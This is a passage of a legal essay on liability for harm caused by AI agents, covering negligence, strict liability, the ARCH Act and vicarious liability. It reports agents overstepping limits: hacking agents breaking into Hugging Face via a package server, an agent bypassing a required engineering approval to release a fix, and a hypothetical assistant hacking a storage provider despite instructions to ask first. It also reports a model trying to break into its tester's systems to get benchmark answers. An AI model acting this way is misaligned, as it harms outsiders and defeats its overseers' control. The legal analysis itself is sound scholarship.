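The same calculation works for single actions. Suppose the software firm that keeps hotel reservations has an agent that sometimes deletes databases. Having an employee check a deletion costs $5, including the delay. One deletion in 10,000 is a mistake, and a mistake costs the hotels and their guests $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per deletion, ten times the cost of checking, so the firm should have a person approve each one.

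The agent also sends booking confirmations. Having an employee read one takes thirty seconds and costs 50 cents. Mistakes are ten times as common here, at one in 1,000, but a wrong confirmation costs about $20 to sort out, so the expected loss is two cents per message. A court would not call the firm careless for sending these messages unread, because reading them would cost 25 times as much as the harm it prevented.

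Strictly, only the loss that the checkpoint would have prevented counts, because reviewers miss some mistakes. If they caught half of the mistaken deletions, the $5 check would prevent $25 of expected loss and still be worth doing.

A firm can also meet the standard without a human checkpoint if something cheaper works as well. It could take away the agent's power to delete, or hold every deletion for a week before it takes effect. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods while people review the purchases once a week. The company can write a one-week right to cancel into its contracts, so that a bad purchase costs much less.

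Break-ins are harder to fit into the formula. None of the 17,000 events in Hugging Face's log was a request to "hack Hugging Face", and many of the individual commands would have looked harmless to a reviewer, so a court would probably ask about a broader precaution, such as requiring approval before any agent in a hacking test connects to a machine outside the test. Nobody has good figures for P when an agent is new. American judges generally instruct jurors on reasonable care without giving them a formula, so in practice lawyers mostly use the numbers to organize an argument.

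### Custom, standards and the EU AI Act

A deployer without checkpoints may point out that its competitors don't have them either. What other firms do is good evidence of what is reasonable, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Only one line supplied its tugs with radios, but Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

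This matters for AI agents because the industry's customs are so new. A deployer can hardly defend itself by pointing to a practice that the industry adopted last year to save money. The case can also help a deployer. If most firms require approval for a harmless step, a firm that doesn't is not careless for that reason alone.

Published standards can fill some of the gap. The Singapore working group, more than 20 people from government, universities, law firms and industry, generally agreed that a company falls short if it has too few safeguards in the area it controls, but found it difficult to say how many are enough. The group also accepted that meaningful human approval becomes harder to sustain as agents get faster. It suggested keeping approval for significant decisions while staff monitor routine work and step in for exceptions. A claimant's lawyer could quote that suggestion against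 a firm that let its agent delete data unsupervised.

*Whose Robot Is It Anyway*, a 2020 law review article, proposes fixed levels of care for AI-based robots, such as a duty to monitor them and a built-in emergency brake. A company that missed one would be presumed negligent, while one that met them all could still be found negligent under the ordinary rules. This would make cases cheaper to decide, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

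The EU AI Act imposes duties of this kind for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. According to Axios, the rules for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Coding agents and booking assistants will often fall outside them.

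A court outside the EU could treat the EU's AI Act as evidence of what a careful company does, but would not have to follow the Act. The effect may be stronger within the EU. In Germany, for example, a person who breaks a law meant to protect others can owe damages even if the loss is purely financial. Whether the AI Act's oversight duties count as such a law is unsettled. Following a regulation does not prove reasonable care, because regulations usually set a minimum.

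### Whether the harm was foreseeable

Negligence covers only harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen, and AI agents do things nobody predicted. If a deployer could escape liability whenever its agent surprised it, a negligence rule would be useless for the agents that most need oversight.

The main reply is that the deployer only has to foresee the kind of harm, not how it happens. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), an eight-year-old boy in Edinburgh knocked a paraffin lamp into a manhole that Post Office workers had left unattended, causing an explosion that burned him severely. The House of Lords allowed the claim because it was foreseeable that the lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not. Singapore's courts follow the same rule. IMDA's paper applies it to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but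 it could foresee that a trading agent might lose people money.

This reply works only if the court describes the harm broadly. "Financial loss" covers both bad trades and theft, while "loss through theft" covers only theft. The working group admitted that the type of harm can be hard to distinguish from the method, and that a general-purpose agent may cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw. Some members answered that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so anyone who uses one has foreseen trouble. Others objected that a court needs a more specific type of harm than "something unexpected".

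The group tested these ideas on an invented case that resembles the Australian fitness-class incident. Alice asks her AI agent to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a document in cloud storage, but the storage provider is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact. In its written reasoning, the agent describes hacking the provider as high-impact, but notes that Alice is asleep and the class might fill up. It breaks in, causes further downtime and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers suffer identity theft.

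Under negligence, the victims could struggle to show that they were owed a duty of care. The group agreed that harm was foreseeable in a general way, but doubted that the company providing the assistant was close enough to the storage provider and its customers to owe them such a duty. It might amount to a duty to the whole world. If there was a duty, the company should have tested whether the agent followed instructions and avoided illegal acts, given Alice a way to approve actions, and disclosed the remaining risks. The company could also argue that hacking was an abnormal escalation for a personal assistant.

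Alice's human checkpoint was only a sentence in her instructions, so the agent could skip it, and did. A member of the group described a real agent that had a bug fix ready and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval and released the fix. A provider that relies on the model to follow an instruction has taken a weaker precaution than one whose software blocks the action until a person agrees. A court applying the Hand formula should treat the two differently, since the second design often costs little more.

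The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took a firmer line on unexpected acts in its July 2026 statement. It considers a developer or deployer highly likely to be liable for harm caused by an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as Pinsent Masons quotes it in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Much depends on how autonomous the system is and what supervision someone exercised, or "should have" exercised, over it. So an English claimant could make the lack of a human checkpoint central to the case.

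The taskforce was more lenient about misuse. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains the taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who is not generally liable when a criminal stabs someone, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. An AI agent's decision does not break the chain in the same way, partly because, if it did, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

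### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has reached a similar result by statute. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers have argued in their defense that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm. Assembly Bill 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" the AI from asserting that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The firm calls the ban narrow but targeted.

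AB 316 does not make anyone liable, and a claimant still has to prove a lack of ordinary care. The California Legislature's analysis describes the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of such care. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) explains that defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. They can also argue that the victim or another company was partly to blame.

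If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence under California law, OpenAI could not defend itself by arguing that its agents chose their own targets, but it could still argue that nobody knew about the flaw in its package server. These two arguments may rest on almost the same facts. Judges will have to stop companies from recasting "the agent did it by itself" as "we could not have known", and the best way to do that is to ask what the company knew and what it did about it.

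### Proving carelessness from the outside

A stranger harmed by an agent has no access to the deployer's logs, settings or test results. In the United States, a claimant whose suit survives the early stages can demand them, but this takes time and money. Some members of the Singapore group thought that even full access might not be enough, because the cause may lie in a model's training data, and nobody can say exactly how much data would have been adequate. Others replied that courts deal with difficult evidence all the time. An agent's written reasoning is also unreliable evidence, since it may not match what produced the action.

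Courts have long had a way around this problem, which is to infer carelessness from the accident itself. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, and the court let him win without showing what had gone wrong, because barrels do not normally fall out of windows if people handle them carefully. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court could draw the same inference when a self-driving car runs a red light. Casey (2020) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that faulty software has killed people before, and that claimants established fault without identifying the faulty line of code.

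Within negligence law, Ramakrishnan would let the jury infer carelessness if a model plainly malfunctions or does something that would be a serious wrong for a human, with no further evidence. He also mentions a stronger version, in which the company would have to prove that it was careful. Most companies in that position would settle, so victims would get better offers without going to trial.

The inference of carelessness is strongest where one company controlled everything, as OpenAI did. If a retailer runs an agent on another company's model and the agent breaks into a supplier's server, the break-in suggests that somebody was careless but does not show which company it was. A missing checkpoint is easier to prove than a flaw in the model, because an engineer can check whether the deployer's software asked for approval before the action, even without knowing why the model acted as it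 did.

The victim still has to show that the checkpoint would have prevented the harm. Suppose an agent's action costs an outsider $1 million, and experts agree that a reviewer would have stopped 40 percent of such actions. The ordinary rule requires the victim to show that prevention was more likely than not, so the victim gets nothing. At 60 percent, the victim would get the full $1 million. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, which would award $400,000 in the first case and $600,000 in the second. Deployers would then pay, on average, for the harm their carelessness caused, but not every court accepts the rule. In 2005 the House of Lords refused to apply it to a late cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott*. The European Union considered a different solution, a presumption that a proven fault caused the harm, but did not adopt it.

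### The gap in American hacking law

If a person had broken into Hugging Face, the company could have used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The Act is mostly a criminal statute, but it lets victims who lost at least $5,000 in a year sue for the cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring their systems.

The hacking offenses apply to someone who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorization, so carelessness by the deployer, however bad, is not enough. Stanciuc notes that intent is hard to attribute to an AI agent acting on its own. The Act also expressly rules out claims for negligent design of software, which protects developers.

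Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston who favors strict liability for advanced AI. Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, yet "no one could be liable under current law". He is right about an unprompted break-in that causes only financial loss, because the economic loss rule may defeat the negligence claim as well.

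The gap has limits. A user who tells an agent to break into a system has the necessary intent, and a deployer that discovers its agent inside someone else's server and lets it continue probably does too. By alleging "willful blindness", LASST is trying to place OpenAI in this second group. If an agent physically injured someone, the victim would not need the hacking law and could sue for negligence as usual.

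Legislators could close the gap without abandoning negligence. According to Stanciuc, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold developers liable when they have not reasonably restricted their models' ability to hack. Liability would still depend on whether developers took reasonable care, but not on whether anyone intended to hack.

### When everyone was careful

The Singapore group concluded that in Alice's case every company might have taken reasonable care and the break-in could still have happened, in which case the storage provider and the victims of identity theft would get nothing under negligence. Freshfields reports the same conclusion for England, where without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls" unless the narrow product liability rules apply. Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that negligence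 may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. The Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care means for a system whose behavior the deployer can't really predict.

A deployer must take more care when its agent is unpredictable. A firm that cannot tell what its agent will do can give it fewer permissions, and the Singapore group thought a deployer's duty could include the choice of task. Someone who gives an unpredictable agent the power to move other people's money may be careless even if the agent works well on most days.

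Defenders of a negligence rule can also reply that the law accepts such losses elsewhere. A pedestrian hit by a careful driver in an unavoidable accident usually has no claim against the driver. Some members of the Singapore group worried that strict liability would treat companies that invested in testing and safeguards the same as those that did not. Others answered that even the careful companies chose to use agents they knew were unpredictable.

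How much this matters depends on how much risk remains. If a checkpoint cut the payments firm's accident rate from 1 percent a year to 0.1 percent, outsiders would still face an expected uncompensated loss of $4,000 a year. Many people would accept that in exchange for cheaper payments, especially if they use the service themselves. Nobody can put a figure on the remaining risk from a laboratory that tests hacking agents with the safety filters off, and the companies whose servers are at risk may get little or nothing from the test.

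## The case for liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability would make the company pay for harm to outsiders even when everyone was careful, whereas negligence law leaves those losses with the outsiders. American courts apply strict liability to a fairly short list of activities, so a claimant would first have to persuade a judge that running an AI agent belongs on that list.

### Reservoirs, dynamite and tigers

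The modern rule comes from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case about a reservoir that flooded a coal mine. A mill owner had hired competent engineers and contractors to build the reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly, and he knew nothing about it. In 1868 the House of Lords held him liable anyway. A person who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes" must pay for the damage that naturally follows if it does.

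Some American courts resisted liability without proof of fault. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbor's property, and New York's highest court refused to make its owners pay unless they were shown to be at fault. "We must have factories, machinery, dams, canals and railroads," the court wrote, reasoning that everyone gained enough from them to put up with the accidents. But in *Spano v. Perini* (1969), the same court held builders strictly liable after 194 sticks of dynamite wrecked a Brooklyn garage 125 feet away. Blasting was lawful and useful, but it was dangerous however carefully the builders did it, and the court saw no reason why the garage's owner should pay for the damage.

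In animal law, the owner of a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls someone, but under the traditional American rule, the owner of a dog is strictly liable only after learning that this particular dog is unusually dangerous. A similar rule could work for agents. A firm whose booking agent has never misbehaved is like the owner of an ordinary dog. OpenAI was more like the owner of a dog known to be dangerous, because its staff had noticed agents with forbidden internet access weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

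### The American test

Courts call the activities on the list "abnormally dangerous", and most courts use one of two versions of the *Restatement* to identify them. Section 520 of the second version, published in 1977, has six factors. A judge weighs them together, and the claimant does not need all six.

Under Section 20 of the third version, from 2010, the claimant must show that the activity creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and that it is not "one of common usage".

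The table applies the six factors to two agents. One answers a retailer's customers and can send email, and the other has offensive hacking skills and live internet access. A "yes" favors strict liability.

| Section 520 factor | Customer-service agent with email | Hacking agent on the live internet |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | No. Most mistakes are wrong answers and misdirected messages | Yes for intrusions, but unclear whether harm to data counts |
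| The harm is likely to be great | Usually no, though a leak of customer records could be serious | Yes, if it can reach a hospital or a utility |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | No. The retailer can limit recipients, attachments and refunds | Disputed |
| The activity is not in common usage | No | Yes, for now |
| The activity is inappropriate to the place | No | Yes. A closed network would be the safer place |
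| The dangers outweigh the value to the community | No | Disputed |

The case for liability without proof of carelessness does not hold for the customer-service agent. Its worst realistic accident is probably forwarding private records because of hidden instructions in an email, and the retailer can prevent most of the damage by blocking it from sending records to unknown addresses. The agent also meets neither condition of section 20.

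The hacking agent has a reasonable chance of qualifying as abnormally dangerous under section 520, and the argument would center on whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk. OpenAI's lawyers would cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a railroad tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago and the cleanup cost the railroad $981,022.75. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the chemical's manufacturer strictly liable because the leak came from someone's carelessness, such as poor maintenance of the car, and negligence law could deal with that.

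A claimant like Hugging Face can argue both that OpenAI was careless and that it should be liable even if it wasn't, but evidence for the first claim can weaken the second. The more evidence it finds that OpenAI should have closed the route through the package server, the easier it becomes to argue that care would have prevented the break-in. A lot also depends on how the judge describes the activity. Good isolation removes most of the risk from "testing hacking agents", but an agent working on the open internet stays dangerous because isolating it would end the activity.

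Section 20 is harder for the claimant because it considers the care taken by potential victims as well as by the company, so OpenAI could point to flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Both versions cover only physical harm to people and property. If a hacking agent shut down a hospital's equipment, an injured patient could recover damages. But even if the judge agreed that the agents were abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face would probably still face the economic loss rule.

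The test also applies more readily to the company running the agent than to the company that trained the model. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things, including guns, reasoning that the danger lies in their use. OpenAI could not rely on this argument because it was running the agents itself.

### What Weil, Lior and Desai argue

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, compares developing frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues that these activities are unusual and create large risks for other people even when those responsible are careful. However sturdy the cage, the owner chose to keep the tiger, and a neighbor injured by the animal gets no benefit from it.

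Strict liability gives a company a reason to limit its activity level, the economists' term for how often it does something risky, as distinct from the care it takes each time. Suppose a laboratory runs hacking tests and, after every reasonable precaution, each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing outsiders a $20 million loss. The expected harm is $2,000 a run. Under a negligence rule the laboratory owes nothing for that harm, so it may run 1,000 tests when 200 would teach it nearly as much, and the extra 800 add $1.6 million to outsiders' expected losses. Under strict liability, it has a reason to stop when the next run isn't worth $2,000.

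The other argument for this kind of liability is that carelessness can be hard to prove. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (Weil, 2024) identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main shortcomings of current law. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil argued that some failures come from behavior that "current science cannot predict or prevent", which leaves a court unable to identify a precaution the company should have taken.

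Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can treat the decision to release or run a model as the careless act. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid said in that case that if cricket could not be played somewhere without substantial risk, nobody should play it there. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows is too harmful for anyone to take.

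I think Ramakrishnan is right about the decision to run a dangerous agent at all, and Weil is right about how often to run it. *Bolton* lets a court find that an activity is too dangerous to carry on at all, but a jury is unlikely to decide that the 201st test was the careless one. Ramakrishnan's own example weakens his position on this second question. A truck driver who takes a longer route for the scenery puts more pedestrians at risk, yet he accepts that few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for that choice. He answers that social norms tolerate scenic driving but not the release of an unpredictable AI system. That may hold for a release that drives a teenager to suicide, but it is less convincing for a few hundred extra tests inside a laboratory.

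In a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, Weil adds that harm from AI should be fairly easy to trace to a particular system and the companies behind it, so liability is a suitable tool. The Hugging Face case partly supports this, although OpenAI took days to recognize the agents as its own. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) thinks American tort law already has the right framework, because advanced AI poses a risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. He also mentions a test at Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible benchmark.

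Anat Lior, the Drexel professor who would let courts infer carelessness from some AI accidents, has gone further in her academic work and argued for strict liability. She mainly compares it to an employer's vicarious liability. She also gives insurers a large role, since they can spread the cost of accidents and charge careless companies more.

Deven Desai, a professor of business law at Georgia Tech and a former litigator, relies more directly on *Rylands* in *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (Factkeepers, 2026; first published in The Conversation). He suggests that a lawyer could use the old rule when a company builds software that is supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer or network, and loses control of it. This is close to what happened in July, when the package server was the escape route, as the mine shafts were in *Rylands*.

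Desai also thinks the industry's own warnings would help claimants. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing included many pages on the extraordinary risks its models could pose. Such warnings are useful evidence that a risk was foreseeable, but lawyers write them to cover almost anything that might go wrong, and they don't establish that careful companies cannot avoid the harm. Desai accepts that the abnormal-danger rule might still fail to restrain AI companies or compensate victims properly.

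### A model law for catastrophes

Legislators can declare an activity abnormally dangerous without waiting for a judge to apply the test. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, a model bill for American states. It declares the development, training and release of a frontier AI model to be abnormally dangerous, so claimants would not have to argue that point under section 520.

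The bill would make only developers liable. It covers a developer that has done a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations (the bill leaves this number in brackets for each state to set) and has a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. Firms that deploy, host or use the model, or build it into products, are exempt, as are universities, unless they share management with the developer. Other laws would still apply to all of them.

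The harm has to reach one of these thresholds:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage within twelve months

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from a single event or add up over twelve months across one developer's models.

A developer could not defend itself by showing that it was careful, or that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and that developer could then seek contributions from the rest. Contracts that shift the cost to customers would be void. A developer could still dispute causation, and would not be liable if its contribution was too remote. Victims could sue alone or as a class, generally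 within six years of discovering the injury. A state's attorney general could seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm is to critical infrastructure.

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes the bill as covering models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bill itself applies this threshold to the company, so a developer that has passed it once would also be liable for its smaller models. The bill's version seems better, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. But a company that reached the same capability without ever doing such a large training run would not be covered.

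The thresholds also produce odd results. If an AI-caused accident killed 99 people and did no other harm, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect. One more death would relieve all 100 families of that burden. The law would also have done nothing for Hugging Face, since even the $100 million worth of computing power that its chief executive asked for is only a tenth of the property threshold.

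### If dangerous agents become common

Common usage rules out strict liability under section 20, and it counts against the claimant under section 520. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread as more developers, including foreign ones, catch up. Claimants would then find it harder to describe those capabilities as unusual. Flying became common in a similar way, and the owner of the Seattle garage had to prove carelessness.

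One reply is that few people carry out the activity. Weil has argued that training a frontier model is plainly uncommon because so few companies can afford the computing power, and Desai thinks the case is strong against a rogue system that most people cannot use. But the commentary to section 20 treats power lines as common, even though a single company may run them, because they reach most buildings. An AI company that serves hundreds of millions of people looks rather like a power company in this respect, but a company running an unreleased hacking agent does not.

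In a 2018 article that Ramakrishnan cites, the economist Steven Shavell called the restriction to uncommon activities a mistake. A risk does not get smaller when more companies take it, and the total harm gets larger. Fletcher's argument from reciprocity, the best defense of the restriction, would still protect people who run no agents after most companies do. So although the objection is a serious problem for a lawsuit under present law, it gives a legislature little reason not to impose liability without proof of carelessness.

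### Benefits that go to other people

Ramakrishnan's main objection concerns benefits that a company cannot charge for. Suppose an agent earns the company a profit of B, benefits everyone else by E, and does harm H to outsiders even when the company takes reasonable care. The agent is worth running if B + E is greater than H, but a strictly liable company will run it only if B is greater than H. The company will therefore shut down a worthwhile agent when H is between B and B + E.

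Under a negligence rule, a careful firm doesn't pay for the harm its agent causes (H), so it keeps the agent running however large H is. When the benefits to outsiders (E) are small, this can leave agents running that do more harm than good, which is the opposite of the mistake under strict liability. The choice between the two rules therefore depends mostly on how large E is.

Ramakrishnan thinks general-purpose models, like the internet, bring large benefits to the wider public. He cites vaccines as a warning, because liability probably drove some makers out of the market and production recovered after Congress shielded them. He also worries that if a developer has to pay whenever a user misuses an answer about, say, safe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse far more often than it should, and sick people will lose useful information.

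An old reply is that a business which cannot pay for the damage it causes should close. In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), sparks from a traction engine burned a haystack, and the judge thought that if the engine's earnings could not cover the damage, the public was better off without it. This argument works only if E is small. Weil and Shavell prefer to keep strict liability and subsidize activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not make a developer less nervous about a particular medical answer, and he doubts that any legislature could design a subsidy that would.

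His argument holds for information, but usually not for agents that take actions. A booking agent mostly benefits the firm and its customers, and the firm can charge the customers, so E is small. Research on dangerous capabilities is a harder case. OpenAI could fairly say that testing how well its models hack helps everyone prepare for them. But a test that stayed inside its network would have given the same benefit, and the public needs the company to have a reason to keep it there.

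*How Should AI Liability Work*, a newsletter essay from Hyperdimensional, raises a more general version of the worry. It argues that software has driven American growth for two decades behind an "implicit liability wall", and that tort suits could stop that growth. The essay suggests contracts as another way to share risk, but they do not help outsiders who never signed one.

Ramakrishnan is open to a narrow strict liability rule. If a model malfunctions in an obvious and serious way, somebody was very probably careless, so making the developer pay automatically would rarely punish careful companies or discourage useful work. He still prefers to let a jury infer carelessness, partly because a company facing ruin would then still have some reason to be careful. If an agent broke into a stranger's server, the two rules would usually lead to the same result, but they would differ if the company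 could persuade a jury that it had not been careless.

### A separate rule for AI

Henderson objected to giving a pedestrian an easier claim against an AI-driven van than against a human driver. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, gives a principled reason for the difference. It argues that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines cannot give, so someone who hands a task to a machine fails the person owed that attention, even if the choice was reasonable, and owes them compensation for the harm. Its examples are autonomous vehicles, robot journalists and facial recognition.

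The argument would also apply to automatic elevators, which replaced attendants, yet few people think passengers lost anything they were entitled to. Dropping "AI" from the rule is an easier way to answer Henderson. A law could cover anyone who runs software that can break into other people's computers without further human instruction. This would include an old-fashioned computer worm but not the retailer's email agent.

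Ramakrishnan would object that the boundary is still hard to draw. An AI model that can attack a power grid by itself is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated code is useful to both attackers and defenders. He thinks any line between them requires the same judgment about risk and benefit that a negligence court would make openly. This is a problem for a rule based on what a model can do, but less of one for a rule based on what a company has set it up to do, because investigators can check whether the agent had hacking tools and live internet access, and whether its safety filters were off.

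### Open models

Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, cannot see how people use the copies, and cannot correct or recall them. It may also earn nothing from the copies, in which case it cannot raise prices to cover claims. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, replies to a related objection from the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who argued that a patchwork of state liability rules would put smaller developers at a disadvantage.

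The loss of control is also why these models are worrying. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source AI, though OpenAI competes with such models. But Ramakrishnan points out that publishing weights lets outside researchers study a model and may help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

The ARCH Act tries to limit how much liability discourages open releases. A developer that releases weights is liable only for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years, and small developers are exempt. A large company might still keep its best model private, which would be a considerable loss if the model was safe. A rule aimed at deployers would avoid most of this problem. If a firm downloaded an open model, gave it hacking tools and connected it to the internet, the firm would be liable for the harm, not the model's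 publisher.

Another possible side effect, according to Kahn, is that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay when other firms have accidents with its AI may prefer to do the work itself, so that it can control the precautions. This too is a problem with making developers pay, not with strict liability itself.

### Whose harm the rule should cover

People who argue about "strict liability for AI" may have very different rules in mind. The broadest would cover every harm. Under that rule, PocketOS could claim compensation from the developer of its coding agent without proving fault, even though PocketOS had accepted the risk. Developers would also pay for their customers' crimes. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches coding so well that a novice learns to hack and empties someone's crypto wallet, and he doubts that any court would make the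 developer pay. None of the arguments for strict liability really supports a rule this broad, and most of the objections target it.

A rule for outsiders only would exclude PocketOS and include Hugging Face and the person displaced from the fitness class. The arguments about bargaining, consent and the risk that remains after reasonable care apply to these victims. They are much weaker for the retailer's email agent, because ordinary precautions remove most of the danger and a lawsuit would cost more than the typical loss. The case is strongest when a deployer gives an agent the means to do serious damage and the agent harms an outsider.

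A catastrophe-only rule like the ARCH Act covers the risks that most worry Weil and the Future of Life Institute. But a victim's need for compensation does not depend on how many others were hurt, and liability works worst for very large harms. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil accepted that a company could not pay the damages for killing a million people and that no plausible insurance policy would cover them. A company already facing bankruptcy has little to lose by making the disaster bigger.

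The bill would leave other claims intact, so a state could pass it and also make deployers strictly liable to outsiders for their most dangerous agents. The strict liability law would need to let victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding their systems. Otherwise, Hugging Face could win its case and still recover almost nothing.

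## The case for treating an AI agent like an employee

Hugging Face would have had a much simpler claim if an OpenAI employee had broken into its servers to finish a work task. It could have sued the employee for a deliberate wrong and OpenAI for the same damages, without proving that OpenAI was careless or that its tests were abnormally dangerous. Some scholars want to give victims of AI agents a similar claim against the firm behind the agent.

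### When an employer pays for its staff

An employer is vicariously liable for any tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment, however careful the employer was. Lawyers call this rule respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". But the employer owes nothing if the employee committed no tort, for example if a courier was driving carefully and a cyclist swerved into the van.

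Respondeat superior makes an employer liable even when it was not at fault, but only if the worker committed a wrong. Suppose a courier company's vans have 100 accidents a year. In 60 of them the driver was careless, and in 10 of those 60 the company was careless too, because it set impossible schedules. If the company were liable only for its own negligence, it would pay for 10 accidents. Under respondeat superior it pays for 60, and under full strict liability it would pay for all 100.

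The scope of employment can include acts the employer has forbidden. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge explained that a master is liable if his cart driver takes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the driver is "going on a frolic of his own". In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. The company had forbidden this but still had to pay, because he was trying to win passengers for it. The American *Restatement (Third) of Agency* similarly excludes an act only if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

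A firm usually does not pay for the torts of an independent contractor. The main test is whether the firm has the right to control how the work is done or only the result. If a shop hires a plumbing company and the plumber floods the apartment next door, the neighbor seeks compensation from the plumbing company, which runs its own business and can buy its own insurance. The main exceptions are especially dangerous work and duties that an organization cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to its patients.

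The shop can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or overseeing the plumber. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply the same two duties to AI. A company that picks an unsuitable agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then delegates parts of the job to other agents, they think negligent supervision fits better.

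### Replacing a clerk with software

Suppose a lender employs clerks to write to people who are behind on their loans. If a clerk falsely tells a borrower's employer that she is a thief, the lender pays. The lender then replaces the clerks with an AI agent. If the law treats the agent as ordinary software, the next victim has to prove that the lender itself was careless, so her claim is weaker because of a staffing decision she knew nothing about. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026, Notre Dame Law Review) quotes the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that nobody should owe less care because they use an AI agent instead of a human one.

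Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that when an AI agent causes harm, the person or company it works for, which lawyers call the principal, should pay. The agent is judgment-proof, meaning it has no assets to pay damages with, and its victims can do little to protect themselves. The principal can monitor the agent, insure against its mistakes and decide how much to use it.

The usual reasons for respondeat superior are that the employer controls the work and profits from it. Control is, if anything, greater with software. A lender can block any message from its AI agent before it goes out, change the agent's instructions for every account at once and switch it off, none of which it can do with a clerk.

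Lior would identify the principal by asking who had the most control and ability to supervise. She discusses a security robot that ran over a toddler at a California shopping center. If the mall sets the robot's route and can monitor it from a distance, the mall is the principal. If the designer knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the mall and the designer share the liability. Lior would let a victim collect the full amount from any one of several principals, so the victim would not have to work out each one's share.

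Another scholar, Yavar Bathaee, would apply the rule only where an autonomous system does critical work or is likely to push the cost of its failures onto others. Lior rejects this limit because she thinks any opaque system is likely to push those costs onto others. The comparison with the clerk supports her, since employers pay for employees' torts in routine jobs as well as dangerous ones.

### Ferguson's view of agents as tools

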